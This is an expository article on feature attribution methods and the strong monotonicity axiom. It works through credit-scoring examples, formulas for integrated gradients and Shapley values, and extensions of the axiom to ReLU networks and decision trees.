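# Strong monotonicity of feature attributions: why a feature's score should not fall when the model responds to it more steeply

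## Feature attributions and the methods compared here

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input of a predictive model contributed to one of its outputs. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute them, mostly for models too complicated to interpret directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. A doctor might use attributions to see which part of a retinal scan led a network to its diagnosis. Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to use them, because rejected applicants have a right to an explanation.

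Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, trained a neural network on simulated records of 50,000 card customers. The network predicted the probability of default from ten features, including the length of the credit history, balances, overdue accounts and recent credit inquiries (requests by lenders to see the applicant's file). For one applicant it predicted a 29.4 percent risk, above the 25 percent cut-off for approval. To explain the refusal, the researchers compared this applicant with an acceptable reference applicant whose predicted risk was 1.6 percent. The gap between the two was 3.241 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default), which the researchers divided among the ten features. They attributed 1.928 to the applicant's shorter credit history,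 1.010 to three inquiries in the past year, and 0.186 to card inquiries over the past two years. They attributed nothing to overdue accounts, since neither applicant had any.

This example has all the parts of an attribution problem. The *model* f is a function that turns a list of numerical features x₁, …, xₙ into one number. Here that number is the log-odds of default; for an image classifier, it would be the score of one class. The *input* x is the case whose prediction needs explaining, here the refused applicant. The *baseline* x' is the reference input, which represents the features being absent or neutral. An *attribution* is the score that a method assigns to one feature for one prediction, so a model with ten features yields ten attributions per applicant.

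Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that attribution needs a baseline because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For image recognition they use an entirely black picture. Lending has no equally obvious baseline, and the choice can change which feature contributes most. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to the score gap when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants who had similar delinquency histories, although the model and the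 applicant's record had not changed. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. A lender could give the baseline the applicant's own values for features the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that the explanation covers only the remaining features.

### Partial derivatives

The *partial derivative* of f in feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Formally it is the limit of

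( f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) ) / h

as h shrinks to zero. In a linear model, f = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, adding h to xᵢ adds bᵢh to the output, so the partial derivative is simply the coefficient bᵢ, and it is the same at every point. Suppose a linear credit model has a coefficient of 0.3 on recent inquiries. Each inquiry then adds 0.3 to the log-odds of default, whoever the applicant is.

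In most models, how steeply the output responds to one feature depends on the values of other features. For example, the partial derivative of f = x₁·x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂. A credit model behaves this way if one more inquiry hurts an applicant with a short credit history more than one with a long history.

A rate is also different from a contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The second investment has a much higher rate, so an extra dollar should go there. But if the investor started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, $105,000 of the final capital came from the first and $10,000 from the second. An attribution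 method aims to measure these contributions, which depend on how far each feature is from its baseline value as well as how steeply the model responds to it.

Some models have points where a partial derivative doesn't exist. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂). Where the two features are equal, raising x₁ slightly raises the output but lowering x₁ slightly leaves it unchanged, so no single rate describes both changes. Decision trees pose a greater problem because their output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundaries.

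### Three formulas

For linear models, practitioners have long multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value to see where a prediction came from. *Gradient-times-input* carries this habit over to other models by putting the partial derivative at the input in the coefficient's place:

attribution of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

The formula has an implicit baseline of zero. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) explains that these products are the first-order terms of an approximation to f(x) − f(0), the change in output when every feature goes from zero to its value in the input.

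*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, has an explicit baseline, and takes the partial derivative at every point on the straight line from x' to x. It averages these and multiplies the average by the feature's change:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( x' + α(x − x') ) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring this average within 5 percent of the integral.

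*Baseline Shapley* uses no derivatives. It applies an idea of the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 asked how players should divide what they have earned together. Start from the baseline and switch the features one at a time to their input values, noting how much the output changes at each switch. The change that goes with a given feature usually depends on which features were switched before it, so the method averages over all possible orders. To write this as a formula, let z(S) be the mixed case in which the features in the set S have their input values and the others their baseline values. With n features,

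attribution of feature i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · ( f(z(S ∪ {i})) − f(z(S)) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Because the method needs nothing except the model's output at the mixed cases, it works for decision trees and for functions with kinks. It gets expensive quickly, however: ten features make 1,024 mixed cases, and Nair and colleagues, whose loan scores come from this method, put the practical limit at around twenty features.

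For a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley all give bᵢxᵢ. With another baseline, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley give bᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), while gradient-times-input still gives bᵢxᵢ.

### The three methods on one small function

The methods give different attributions once features interact, as the product of two features shows. For f = x₁·x₂, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also uses this example.

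For gradient-times-input, the partial derivative with respect to x₁ at the input is x₂ = 1, and multiplying it by x₁ = 1 gives 1. The same calculation for x₂ also gives 1, so the attributions are (1, 1).

For integrated gradients, the straight line from baseline to input passes through the points (α, α), where the partial derivative in x₁ is α. This averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1. Since x₁ changes by 1, its attribution is 1/2, and x₂ also gets 1/2. Evaluating the derivative numerically at the end of each of m equal steps gives (m + 1)/(2m), which is 0.525 with twenty steps and 0.502 with three hundred. A single step gives 1, the same as gradient-times-input, which is the one-step version of integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

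Baseline Shapley averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched from 0 to 1. If x₁ goes first, switching it changes nothing, because x₂ is still 0. If x₁ goes second, x₂ is already 1 and the output rises by 1. The average is 1/2, and the attributions are again (1/2, 1/2).

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley agree here because the function is a product of two features, and for such products they agree whatever the baseline. They do not agree in general. Sundararajan and Najmi compare them on (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), where the output rises from 0 to 216. Integrated gradients splits the 216 in proportion to the features' values, giving 180 and 36. Baseline Shapley gives the first feature 170, the average of its effect when it changes first (125) and when it changes second (215), and gives the other feature the remaining 46. Gradient-times-input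 multiplies each feature's value by its partial derivative at the input, which is 3·6² = 108 for both features, so the attributions are 540 and 108.

| Method | x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) | Sum | (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 1, 1 | 2 | 540, 108 | 648 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 180, 36 | 216 |
| Baseline Shapley | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 170, 46 | 216 |
| Actual change in output | | 1 | | 216 |

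Changing the baseline can change the scores here too. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), only the second feature differs from the input (1, 1), and both integrated gradients and baseline Shapley give (0, 1). Gradient-times-input still gives (1, 1).

### Completeness and linearity

The output of the product rose by 1, yet the gradient-times-input scores add up to 2. A method has *completeness* if its attributions always add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline:

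a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x')

This property is also called efficiency or local accuracy. Baseline Shapley has it because the successive changes in any one order of switching add up to f(x) − f(x'), and averaging over orders keeps that total. Integrated gradients has it because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the rates of change along a path gives the whole change between its ends. The loan scores above also have it, since all ten, including a few too small to mention, sum to exactly 3.241.

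Gradient-times-input satisfies completeness on linear models but not in general, where its attributions can add up to more or less than the change in the score. On the product, the total is too large because the method credits each feature at the rate that applies once the other feature has reached its final value. The total can be too small when a score rises with a single feature x until x = 1 and then levels off. At x = 2 the score is 1 higher than at x = 0, but the attribution is 0 because the curve is flat there. Ranking features does not require completeness, but a lender needs it to report that short credit history made up 60 percent of the gap.

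The second property is linearity. A *linear method* gives a weighted sum of models the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. If feature i receives aᵢ for model f and cᵢ for model g, then it must receive p·aᵢ + q·cᵢ for the model p·f + q·g, for any numbers p and q. The models f and g can themselves be nonlinear. If a lender scores applicants by the average of two models, it can use a linear method to explain each model separately and then average the attributions.

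All three methods are linear in the model. The derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, so gradient-times-input is linear, and averaging along a line preserves linearity. Baseline Shapley adds and subtracts the model's outputs with weights that do not depend on the model. Linearity makes it easier to compare two models, because the difference between a feature's scores for f and g is its score for the single function f − g.

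### Why researchers state axioms

For the product, one method gives (1, 1) and two give (1/2, 1/2), and no measurement can settle which is right. Trained networks are harder still, because an odd-looking attribution may come from a flaw in the method or may accurately reflect an odd model. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the usual experiments, such as altering the highest-scoring pixels and checking whether the output falls, and found none that could distinguish the two cases. The output may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data.

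*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) still describes the true explanation for real-world data as "fundamentally ill-defined", because it depends on what the network happens to have learned. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) avoid this problem by building artificial data from which they can remove a component cleanly. They define the component's true importance as the resulting drop in the model's output. This definition is sensible, but it is still a convention. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with removal meaning that a feature is set to zero, it gives each feature 1, which matches gradient-times-input and violates completeness.

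Many researchers therefore state general requirements, called axioms, and prove which methods meet them. These axioms include completeness, linearity and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity, which Sundararajan and Najmi set out in an appendix, constrains how a feature's score may differ between two models.

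## The requirement stated exactly

Sundararajan and Najmi consider two models, f₁ and f₂, with the same features and the same domain, which is the set of inputs the models accept. Suppose that for some feature i

∂f₂/∂xᵢ(x) ≥ ∂f₁/∂xᵢ(x) ≥ 0 at every point x of the domain.

Strong monotonicity then requires that

| aᵢ(f₂) | ≥ | aᵢ(f₁) |

where aᵢ(f) is the attribution of feature i for the model f, and the bars denote its magnitude, the size of the number without its sign. A method satisfies the axiom if this holds for every pair of models that meets the condition, so one counterexample is enough to show that a method fails.

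They illustrate this with two linear models that differ only in the coefficient of one feature, which is small and positive in f₁ and large and positive in f₂. They find it reasonable that this feature should get a larger attribution in f₂. For example, the coefficient on recent inquiries in a credit model might be 0.3 in one version and 0.5 in another. For an applicant with three inquiries and a baseline with none, the feature's scores are 0.9 and 1.5.

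Strong monotonicity's condition concerns only feature i, so the two models can differ in any way in their response to the other features. The axiom therefore constrains a feature's score but not its rank or its share of the total. For example, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), changing the model from f₁ = x₁ + x₂ to f₂ = 2x₁ + 100x₂ raises the score of x₁ from 1 to 2, which satisfies the axiom, but lowers its share of the total from 1/2 to 1/51.

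The models also do not have to be linear. Let f₁ = x₁·x₂ and f₂ = x₁, with both features between 0 and 1. The partial derivative in x₁ is x₂ for f₁ and 1 for f₂, so f₂ is at least as steep everywhere. At (1, 1), integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both give x₁ a score of 1/2 for f₁ and 1 for f₂. Gradient-times-input gives 1 for both models, which is consistent with the axiom because the score does not fall. If x₂ could also be negative, f₁ would sometimes decrease as x₁ increased, and the axiom would no longer apply to this pair.

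In a footnote, Sundararajan and Najmi call their axiom a slight generalisation of a cost-sharing axiom that the economist H. P. Young published in 1985. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, had already used the name "strong monotonicity" for a condition on games in which groups of players earn money together. If a player adds at least as much to every group in one game as in another, the player's share must be at least as large in the first game. The word "strong" distinguishes this condition from an older one by the game theorist Nimrod Megiddo, which applies only when the full group earns more and every smaller group earns the same as before.

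Young's *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation* (1985) gives a version closer to partial derivatives. A firm has to divide the cost of shared facilities among its products, and its accounting method can give product managers reasons to change how they produce. Young wanted the method to reward efficiency. If the marginal cost of a product (the cost of making slightly more of it) falls at every level of production, the firm should charge that product less per unit. Sundararajan and Najmi define cost-sharing problems so that quantities are never negative and costs never fall when quantities rise. In a predictive model, features can lie below their baseline values and raising a feature can lower the output, so an axiom for attributions has to account for signs.

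### Signs, magnitudes and the domain

Without the condition that both derivatives be at least zero, no method with completeness could satisfy strong monotonicity. Let f₁ = −5x and f₂ = −x, with input 1 and baseline 0. Completeness requires the only feature to receive the whole change in output, which is −5 for f₁ and −1 for f₂. The derivative rises from −5 to −1, so strong monotonicity without the condition would require the magnitude of the score not to fall, but it falls from 5 to 1.

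The sign condition also means that the axiom, as written, does not apply to features that lower the output. A longer credit history usually reduces the predicted risk of default, so the axiom does not compare two default models on this feature. A lender can get around this by modelling the log-odds of repayment, which are the log-odds of default with the opposite sign. When a model's output changes sign, a linear method's scores change sign too. Any linear method that satisfies strong monotonicity therefore also satisfies a matching condition for features that lower the output. If f₁ never rises as the feature increases, and f₂ falls at least as steeply as f₁ everywhere, the feature's score must be at least as large in magnitude for f₂.

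The requirement must compare the magnitudes of scores when the feature lies below its baseline. Suppose the model changes from x to 3x, the input is −2 and the baseline is 0. The signed score falls from −2 to −6, even though the model responds three times as steeply. The same thing happens when a lender compares an applicant who has one recent inquiry with a reference applicant who has three. If the coefficient rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the score for inquiries falls from −0.6 to −1.0, and inquiries count more in the applicant's favour. *Explaining Risks* (2025) uses monotonicity to compare two credit scoring models, and states the inequality for signed scores. That is correct for features at or above their baseline, but for features below it, the steeper model should have the lower signed score.

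Because strong monotonicity uses magnitudes, it does not constrain the direction of the scores. If a method satisfies the axiom, reversing the sign of all its scores produces another method that also satisfies it, even though the new scores would indicate that refused applicants' inquiries had helped them.

The condition must also hold at every point of the domain, because an axiom that required it only at the input would contradict completeness. Let f₁ = x and f₂ = x², with input 0.8 and baseline 0. At the input, f₁ has slope 1 and f₂ has slope 1.6. But f₂ is flatter than f₁ below 0.5, and between the baseline and the input it rises by only 0.64, while f₁ rises by 0.8. A complete method must give these rises as the scores, so f₂ gets the lower score despite being steeper at the input.

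Whether the axiom applies can depend on how far the domain extends. In another example, Sundararajan and Najmi compare √x + y with x + y and restrict both features to values of at least 1. The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), which is at most 1/2 on this domain, so x + y is always steeper in x. If x could go down to zero, the condition would fail, because √x is steeper than x wherever x is below 1/4. The score for x could then be lower under x + y than under √x + y, because going from 0 to 0.25 raises √x by 0.5 and x by only 0.25.

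The input and the baseline must stay the same when the model changes, though the statement leaves this implicit. Suppose a lender raises the coefficient on inquiries from 0.3 to 0.5 and also changes the reference applicant from one with no inquiries to one with two. For an applicant with three inquiries, the attribution score for inquiries falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This doesn't violate the requirement, because the two scores use different baselines. Demand monotonicity covers a different comparison, in which the input changes and the model stays fixed.

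The inequality between the scores allows ties and sometimes requires them. If two models have the same non-negative partial derivative in a feature at every point, the condition holds in both directions, so the feature's two scores must be equal in magnitude. For example, x₁'s score must have the same magnitude in x₁ + x₂ as in x₁ + x₂³. Similarly, strong monotonicity in Young's games means that a player's share can depend only on what that player adds to each group. Because ties are allowed, some useless methods also meet the requirement, such as one that gives every feature a score of 1 whatever the model.

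### Scores per unit of change

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn avoid both the sign condition and the magnitudes. They divide a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline value, and call the result the *per-unit attribution*. For smooth models, their monotonicity axiom requires that if

∂f₁/∂xᵢ(x) ≤ ∂f₂/∂xᵢ(x) at every point x between the baseline and the input,

then

aᵢ(f₁) / (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ≤ aᵢ(f₂) / (xᵢ − x'ᵢ).

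Dividing the score by the feature's distance from its baseline works because it turns a contribution back into a rate. If the feature lies below its baseline, the score and the distance both change sign, so the changes cancel. The table applies this to single-feature models with a baseline of 0. The slope rises in each row, but only the per-unit attribution always rises with it.

| Change of model | Input | Signed score | Magnitude | Per-unit attribution |
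|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to 3x | 2 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 1 to 3 |
| x to 3x | −2 | −2 to −6 | 2 to 6 | 1 to 3 |
| −5x to −x | 1 | −5 to −1 | 5 to 1 | −5 to −1 |
| −5x to −x | −2 | 10 to 2 | 10 to 2 | −5 to −1 |

The per-unit version is also more demanding because it restricts the two models only at points between the baseline and the input, meaning points where each feature lies between its baseline and input values. The models may behave in any way outside this box. A method that uses the model's output elsewhere, for instance at other people's records, could therefore satisfy the axiom of Sundararajan and Najmi and still violate this one.

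For smooth models, the per-unit version implies the original one if the method scores any feature the model ignores as zero. A model that never responds negatively to feature i is at least as steep in that feature as a model that ignores it, so its per-unit attribution must be at least zero. If f₂ is steeper still, its per-unit attribution must be at least as large as the first model's. Multiplying these two non-negative numbers by the same distance preserves their order, which gives the inequality between magnitudes.

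The reverse needs more assumptions. Suppose the method is linear and gives a linear model the usual scores, coefficient times change. Write Δ for the feature's change, xᵢ − x'ᵢ, and let g = f₂ − f₁ be a function whose slope in feature i is never negative. For any positive number M, the model Mxᵢ + g is at least as steep in feature i as Mxᵢ, so strong monotonicity requires

| MΔ + aᵢ(g) | ≥ | MΔ |.

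If aᵢ(g) and Δ had opposite signs, the left side would be smaller than the right side for large enough M. So aᵢ(g)/Δ cannot be negative. By linearity, aᵢ(g) = aᵢ(f₂) − aᵢ(f₁), which gives the per-unit inequality. For such methods the two versions agree, provided f₂ is at least as steep as f₁ on the whole domain. The argument does not depend on the sign of f₁'s slope, so it also covers models whose output falls as the feature rises.

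We can't divide by the distance when a feature equals its baseline value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore add a rule that such a feature must score 0, which they derive from how scores behave near the baseline. Suppose each extra inquiry adds between 0.2 and 0.6 to an applicant's log-odds of default, depending on the other features. If the method satisfies completeness and gives a score of 0 to features the model ignores, then inquiries must get exactly 0.2 per unit in the linear model 0.2xᵢ and 0.6 per unit in 0.6xᵢ. By monotonicity, the per-unit attribution in the actual model lies between these two values. If an applicant has three more inquiries than the baseline, the feature's score is between 0.6 and 1.8, and if the applicant has one more, it is between 0.2 and 0.6. Both bounds approach zero as the difference from the baseline does, so the score must too.

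The original axiom does not include this rule. Gradient-times-input breaks it on the product x₁·x₂ with baseline (1, 0), where it gives x₁ a score of 1 although x₁ has not changed. A stronger axiom, symmetric monotonicity, compares one feature in one model with a different feature in another.

### Kinks in neural networks

All of these definitions use partial derivatives, which many models lack at some points. Most neural networks contain the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which has slope 0 for negative s, slope 1 for positive s, and no derivative at s = 0. Software still has to return a number there. Any value from 0 to 1 would be defensible, and the libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0 (*Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, 2021).

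This convention can give one function two different slopes at the same point. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out that ReLU(−s) + s equals ReLU(s). If the slope of ReLU at zero is set to 0, the usual rules of differentiation give a slope of 1 at zero for the first expression and 0 for the second.

Kinks usually make no difference to integrated gradients, because the line from baseline to input crosses them at isolated points, which do not affect an average. But the line can also run along a kink. For max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the two features are equal at every point on the line, so the gradient is undefined there and integrated gradients has no value, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note.

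A program would still produce scores, but they would depend on how the programmer wrote the maximum. If it is written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the convention gives slopes of 0 and 1 along the whole line, so the attributions are (0, 1). If the same function is written as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, they are (1, 0). Strong monotonicity should rule out this difference, since a function is as steep as itself, but its condition refers to derivatives that do not exist here.

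One better way to treat the kink is to replace ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^(ks))/k, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as k grows and has slope 1/2 at zero. Integrated gradients then gives (1/2, 1/2) for either way of writing the maximum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the integrated gradients of such approximations converge to those of the original network when the line meets the kinks only at a negligible set of points.

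Economists had met the same difficulty in cost sharing, where the cost function has kinks because the cheapest way to produce a set of goods often changes abruptly as the quantities change. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, studied a method that moves each point on the line slightly in a random direction, takes the slope there, and averages over the directions. For the maximum, half the moves put x₁ ahead and half put x₂ ahead, so each feature again gets 1/2. Baseline Shapley also gives 1/2 each, because whichever feature is switched first raises the output by 1.

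To extend their axiom to ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace the derivatives with secants, which are average slopes over a short step. Around every point there must be some distance within which any step z, up or down, satisfies

( f₁(…, xᵢ + z, …) − f₁(x) ) / z ≤ ( f₂(…, xᵢ + z, …) − f₂(x) ) / z.

At the kink of max(x₁, x₂), the average slopes in x₁ are 1 and 0, so the model that outputs x₁ is at least as steep in x₁ as the maximum, even on the diagonal. But the axiom applies only where integrated gradients is defined, so it gives no basis for choosing between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

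### Decision trees and a version without derivatives

Requiring the strong monotonicity inequality only where the derivatives exist works for ReLU networks but not for decision trees. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it cannot rise or fall without a nonzero slope. A tree's output changes only at jumps, where the derivative does not exist, so the restricted requirement ignores those changes. Suppose one tree adds 0.2 to the log-odds of default when an applicant has three or more inquiries, and another adds 1.0 at the same threshold. Both derivatives are zero away from the threshold, so 0 ≥ 0 ≥ 0 holds whichever tree comes first. The restricted axiom would therefore force the two trees' scores for inquiries to be equal in magnitude.

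If derivatives are compared only where they exist, they are zero for every tree, so the axiom treats a tree that subtracts 1.0 at the inquiries threshold the same as one that never uses inquiries. If features that a model ignores score zero, then every feature of every tree would have to score zero, and completeness would fail. If the derivative must instead exist everywhere, the condition never holds for a tree that jumps, and the axiom places no constraint on its scores. When a lender averages a neural network with a set of trees, the derivatives reflect only the network's half of the model.

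A better solution is to compare changes in the output over steps of any size. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends the same approach for measuring feature effects in trees, since a large enough step will often cross a jump. Strong monotonicity then takes the following form. If, for every point x in the domain and every h > 0 that keeps the point in the domain,

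f₂(…, xᵢ + h, …) − f₂(x) ≥ f₁(…, xᵢ + h, …) − f₁(x) ≥ 0,

then | aᵢ(f₂) | ≥ | aᵢ(f₁) |. Put more briefly, f₁ and f₂ − f₁ must both be non-decreasing in feature i.

Sundararajan and Najmi do not state this version, but it is equivalent to theirs for smooth models if the feature can take every value in an interval. A smooth function is non-decreasing in a feature exactly when its partial derivative with respect to that feature is never negative. The secant inequality also reduces to this condition on f₂ − f₁. If no sufficiently small increase in the feature from any point lowers f₂ − f₁, no large increase can lower it either, because a large increase is made up of small ones.

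The condition holds for the two trees with the same threshold. The second tree's output minus the first's is 0 below three inquiries and 0.8 from three upwards, so it never falls, and the score for inquiries must be at least as large for the second tree. For an applicant with four inquiries and a baseline with none, a complete method gives a score of 0.2 for the first tree and 1.0 for the second. If the second tree's threshold moves to five inquiries, the difference falls by 0.2 at three inquiries before it rises by 1.0 at five, so the condition fails. It should fail, because the same applicant has not reached the second tree's threshold and gets a score of 0 for that tree, less than the 0.2 for the first.

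The condition is easy to recognise in gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding trees one at a time. If neither the current model nor the new tree ever lowers the predicted risk when the number of inquiries rises, adding the tree must not shrink the attribution score for inquiries.

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends integrated gradients to lenders' scoring systems that combine trees with other models. Its construction connects the derivative-free version of strong monotonicity to the original. It replaces a jump with a ramp, which has a slope, and then shrinks the ramp's width toward zero. A ramp of height 1.0 is five times as steep as a ramp of height 0.2 with the same width. The original condition therefore holds at every width, except at the corners of the ramps, and in the limit the ramps become the two trees with the same threshold.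 If a jump depends on only one feature, that feature receives all the credit for it in the limit.

Haimanko had used a derivative-free monotonicity axiom for cost functions. If f − g never falls as any quantity rises, then every good's price under f must be at least its price under g. This axiom applies only when the difference is non-decreasing in every good, whereas strong monotonicity needs it to be non-decreasing only in the feature being compared. The derivative-free version also resembles consistency, which Sarpong and Commey include in their catalogue of axioms. But consistency concerns only what a feature adds to each combination of present features, while the derivative-free version requires the inequality to hold for steps of every size from every point.

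The new form also makes sense for features that cannot change slightly, such as a count of inquiries or a yes-or-no answer. But if the domain contains only whole numbers of inquiries, the condition does not constrain the model's formula between them. Integrated gradients uses the slope at these intermediate values, so a test of that method needs a domain that includes them.

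## Why a trustworthy explanation should meet it, and the objections

Sundararajan and Najmi defend strong monotonicity only with their example of two linear models, and they don't mention trust. A fuller case combines this example with older arguments from economics and machine learning. It needs three premises:

1. People read a feature's attribution as a measure of how much the model relies on the feature.
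2. A model that responds to a feature at least as steeply at every point, and never negatively, relies on it at least as much.
3. People compare attributions between models, or between versions of the same model.

Suppose all three are true, and a method lowers a feature's score after the model becomes steeper in that feature. Readers will conclude that the model relies on the feature less than before, when it relies on it at least as much. An explanation that misleads readers this way is not trustworthy.

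### Managers, model updates and audits

A small example shows why Young wanted cost accounting to reward efficiency. Suppose a firm has two managers, each responsible for one product, and makes 10 units of each. Every unit adds 4 to the total cost, which is therefore 80. The firm charges each manager half the total, or 4 per unit. One manager then cuts their product's marginal cost from 4 to 3, while the other product's rises to 7. The total is now 30 + 70 = 100, so each manager pays 50. The manager who made a product cheaper at every level of output now pays 5 per unit instead of 4, and has little reason to look for further savings.

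A method that divides a change in output equally among the features satisfies completeness but has the same fault. With input (10, 10) and baseline (0, 0), it lowers the score of x₁ from 50 to 40 when the model changes from 3x₁ + 7x₂ to 4x₁ + 4x₂, even though the second model responds more steeply to x₁.

Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, argues that monotonicity matters most where the underlying game changes, as it does in cost allocation. A credit model that a lender updates every few months is similar because people will compare the new explanations with the old ones. Lundberg and Lee brought the idea into machine learning in 2017 with SHAP, a method that applies the Shapley value to a model's features, and called their version consistency. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains the intuition in a footnote, which says that if a function relies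 heavily on a feature, the score reflects it. It also says that Lundberg and Lee give no strong reason to connect such properties with real-world needs.

One such reason comes from audits. Suppose a regulator asks a lender to reduce the influence of a protected feature, such as age, and the developer produces a new model that responds to age more steeply at every point. If the attribution method violates strong monotonicity, the score for age may fall anyway, and the developer can present the change as an improvement. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a case in which a feature's conditional Shapley score falls to zero although the model has become steeper in that feature. Conditional Shapley is a variant that uses the model's expected output given the features already known. A developer could also end up with a steeper model by accident, by training several versions and picking the one with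 the lowest score for age.

If the method satisfies the axiom and the old model never responded negatively to age, the regulator can conclude from a fall in the score that the new model is less steep in age at some point. Under the per-unit version, that point must lie between the baseline and the applicant. This guarantee is modest, because the new model could still be steeper for most other applicants, and it holds only if both reports use the same applicant and the same baseline. With a method that violates the axiom, the regulator cannot draw this conclusion from a fall in the score.

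### A contribution is not a slope

One can object that an attribution is meant to explain one prediction relative to one baseline, not to measure how much the model relies on a feature in general. If an applicant and the baseline both have no recent inquiries, inquiries should get a score of 0 however steeply the model responds to them.

That is true, but the axiom allows it, because two scores of 0 are a tie. The axiom also makes sense for readers who think in terms of contributions. The derivative-free version shows that when f₁ and f₂ meet the condition, replacing a feature's baseline value with the applicant's changes the output of f₂ at least as much as that of f₁, whatever values the other features have. It would be odd for the feature to contribute less in f₂ when every such replacement has at least as large an effect there.

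*Trustworthy Machine Learning* raises a more general objection. It states strong monotonicity in terms of finite changes, comparing how much each model's output drops when someone removes the feature from each combination of present features. It calls the property "very reasonable" but adds that it "should not be deemed crucial", and it regards no attribution axiom as absolutely necessary. It points out that researchers who start from axioms usually conclude that only their own method satisfies them all, and that different researchers choose different axioms. This is a good reason not to adopt a method merely because it follows from a list of axioms. It is less useful for defending a method that violates strong monotonicity, because the defender still has to explain what a falling score means.

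Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider the usual axioms too restrictive. They prove that completeness, linearity and a zero score for ignored features keep a method close to gradient-times-input when the model has little curvature, as long as small changes in the model cause only small changes in the scores. They keep only linearity, and build attributions up from very simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. For two features between 0 and 1, one choice of building blocks leads to these scores:

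score of x₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy,  score of x₂ = ∫₀¹ f(y, x₂) dy.

Each score is the model's average output when one feature keeps its value and the other varies over its whole range. This is a sensible way to describe typical predictions, but adding 1 to every prediction raises both scores by 1 without changing any slope. If the slopes are never negative, strong monotonicity requires each score to keep the same magnitude, so this method violates it. Anyone who reads these scores as measures of reliance would wrongly conclude that this change made both features more influential.

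### Describing the model or the data

The second premise assumes that an attribution should describe the model. Some researchers want it to describe the data too. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The model outputs x₂ and ignores x₁, and the input is (1, 1). Conditional Shapley starts from the average output, 0. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output to 0.8, because x₂ is then probably high, and learning x₂ adds the remaining 0.2. If we learn x₂ first, it adds 1 and x₁ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a score of 0.4 and x₂ a score of 0.6.

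Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such scores could lead a fairness auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a forbidden feature. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features. The model used only three of them, but conditional Shapley still gave the other seven non-zero scores.

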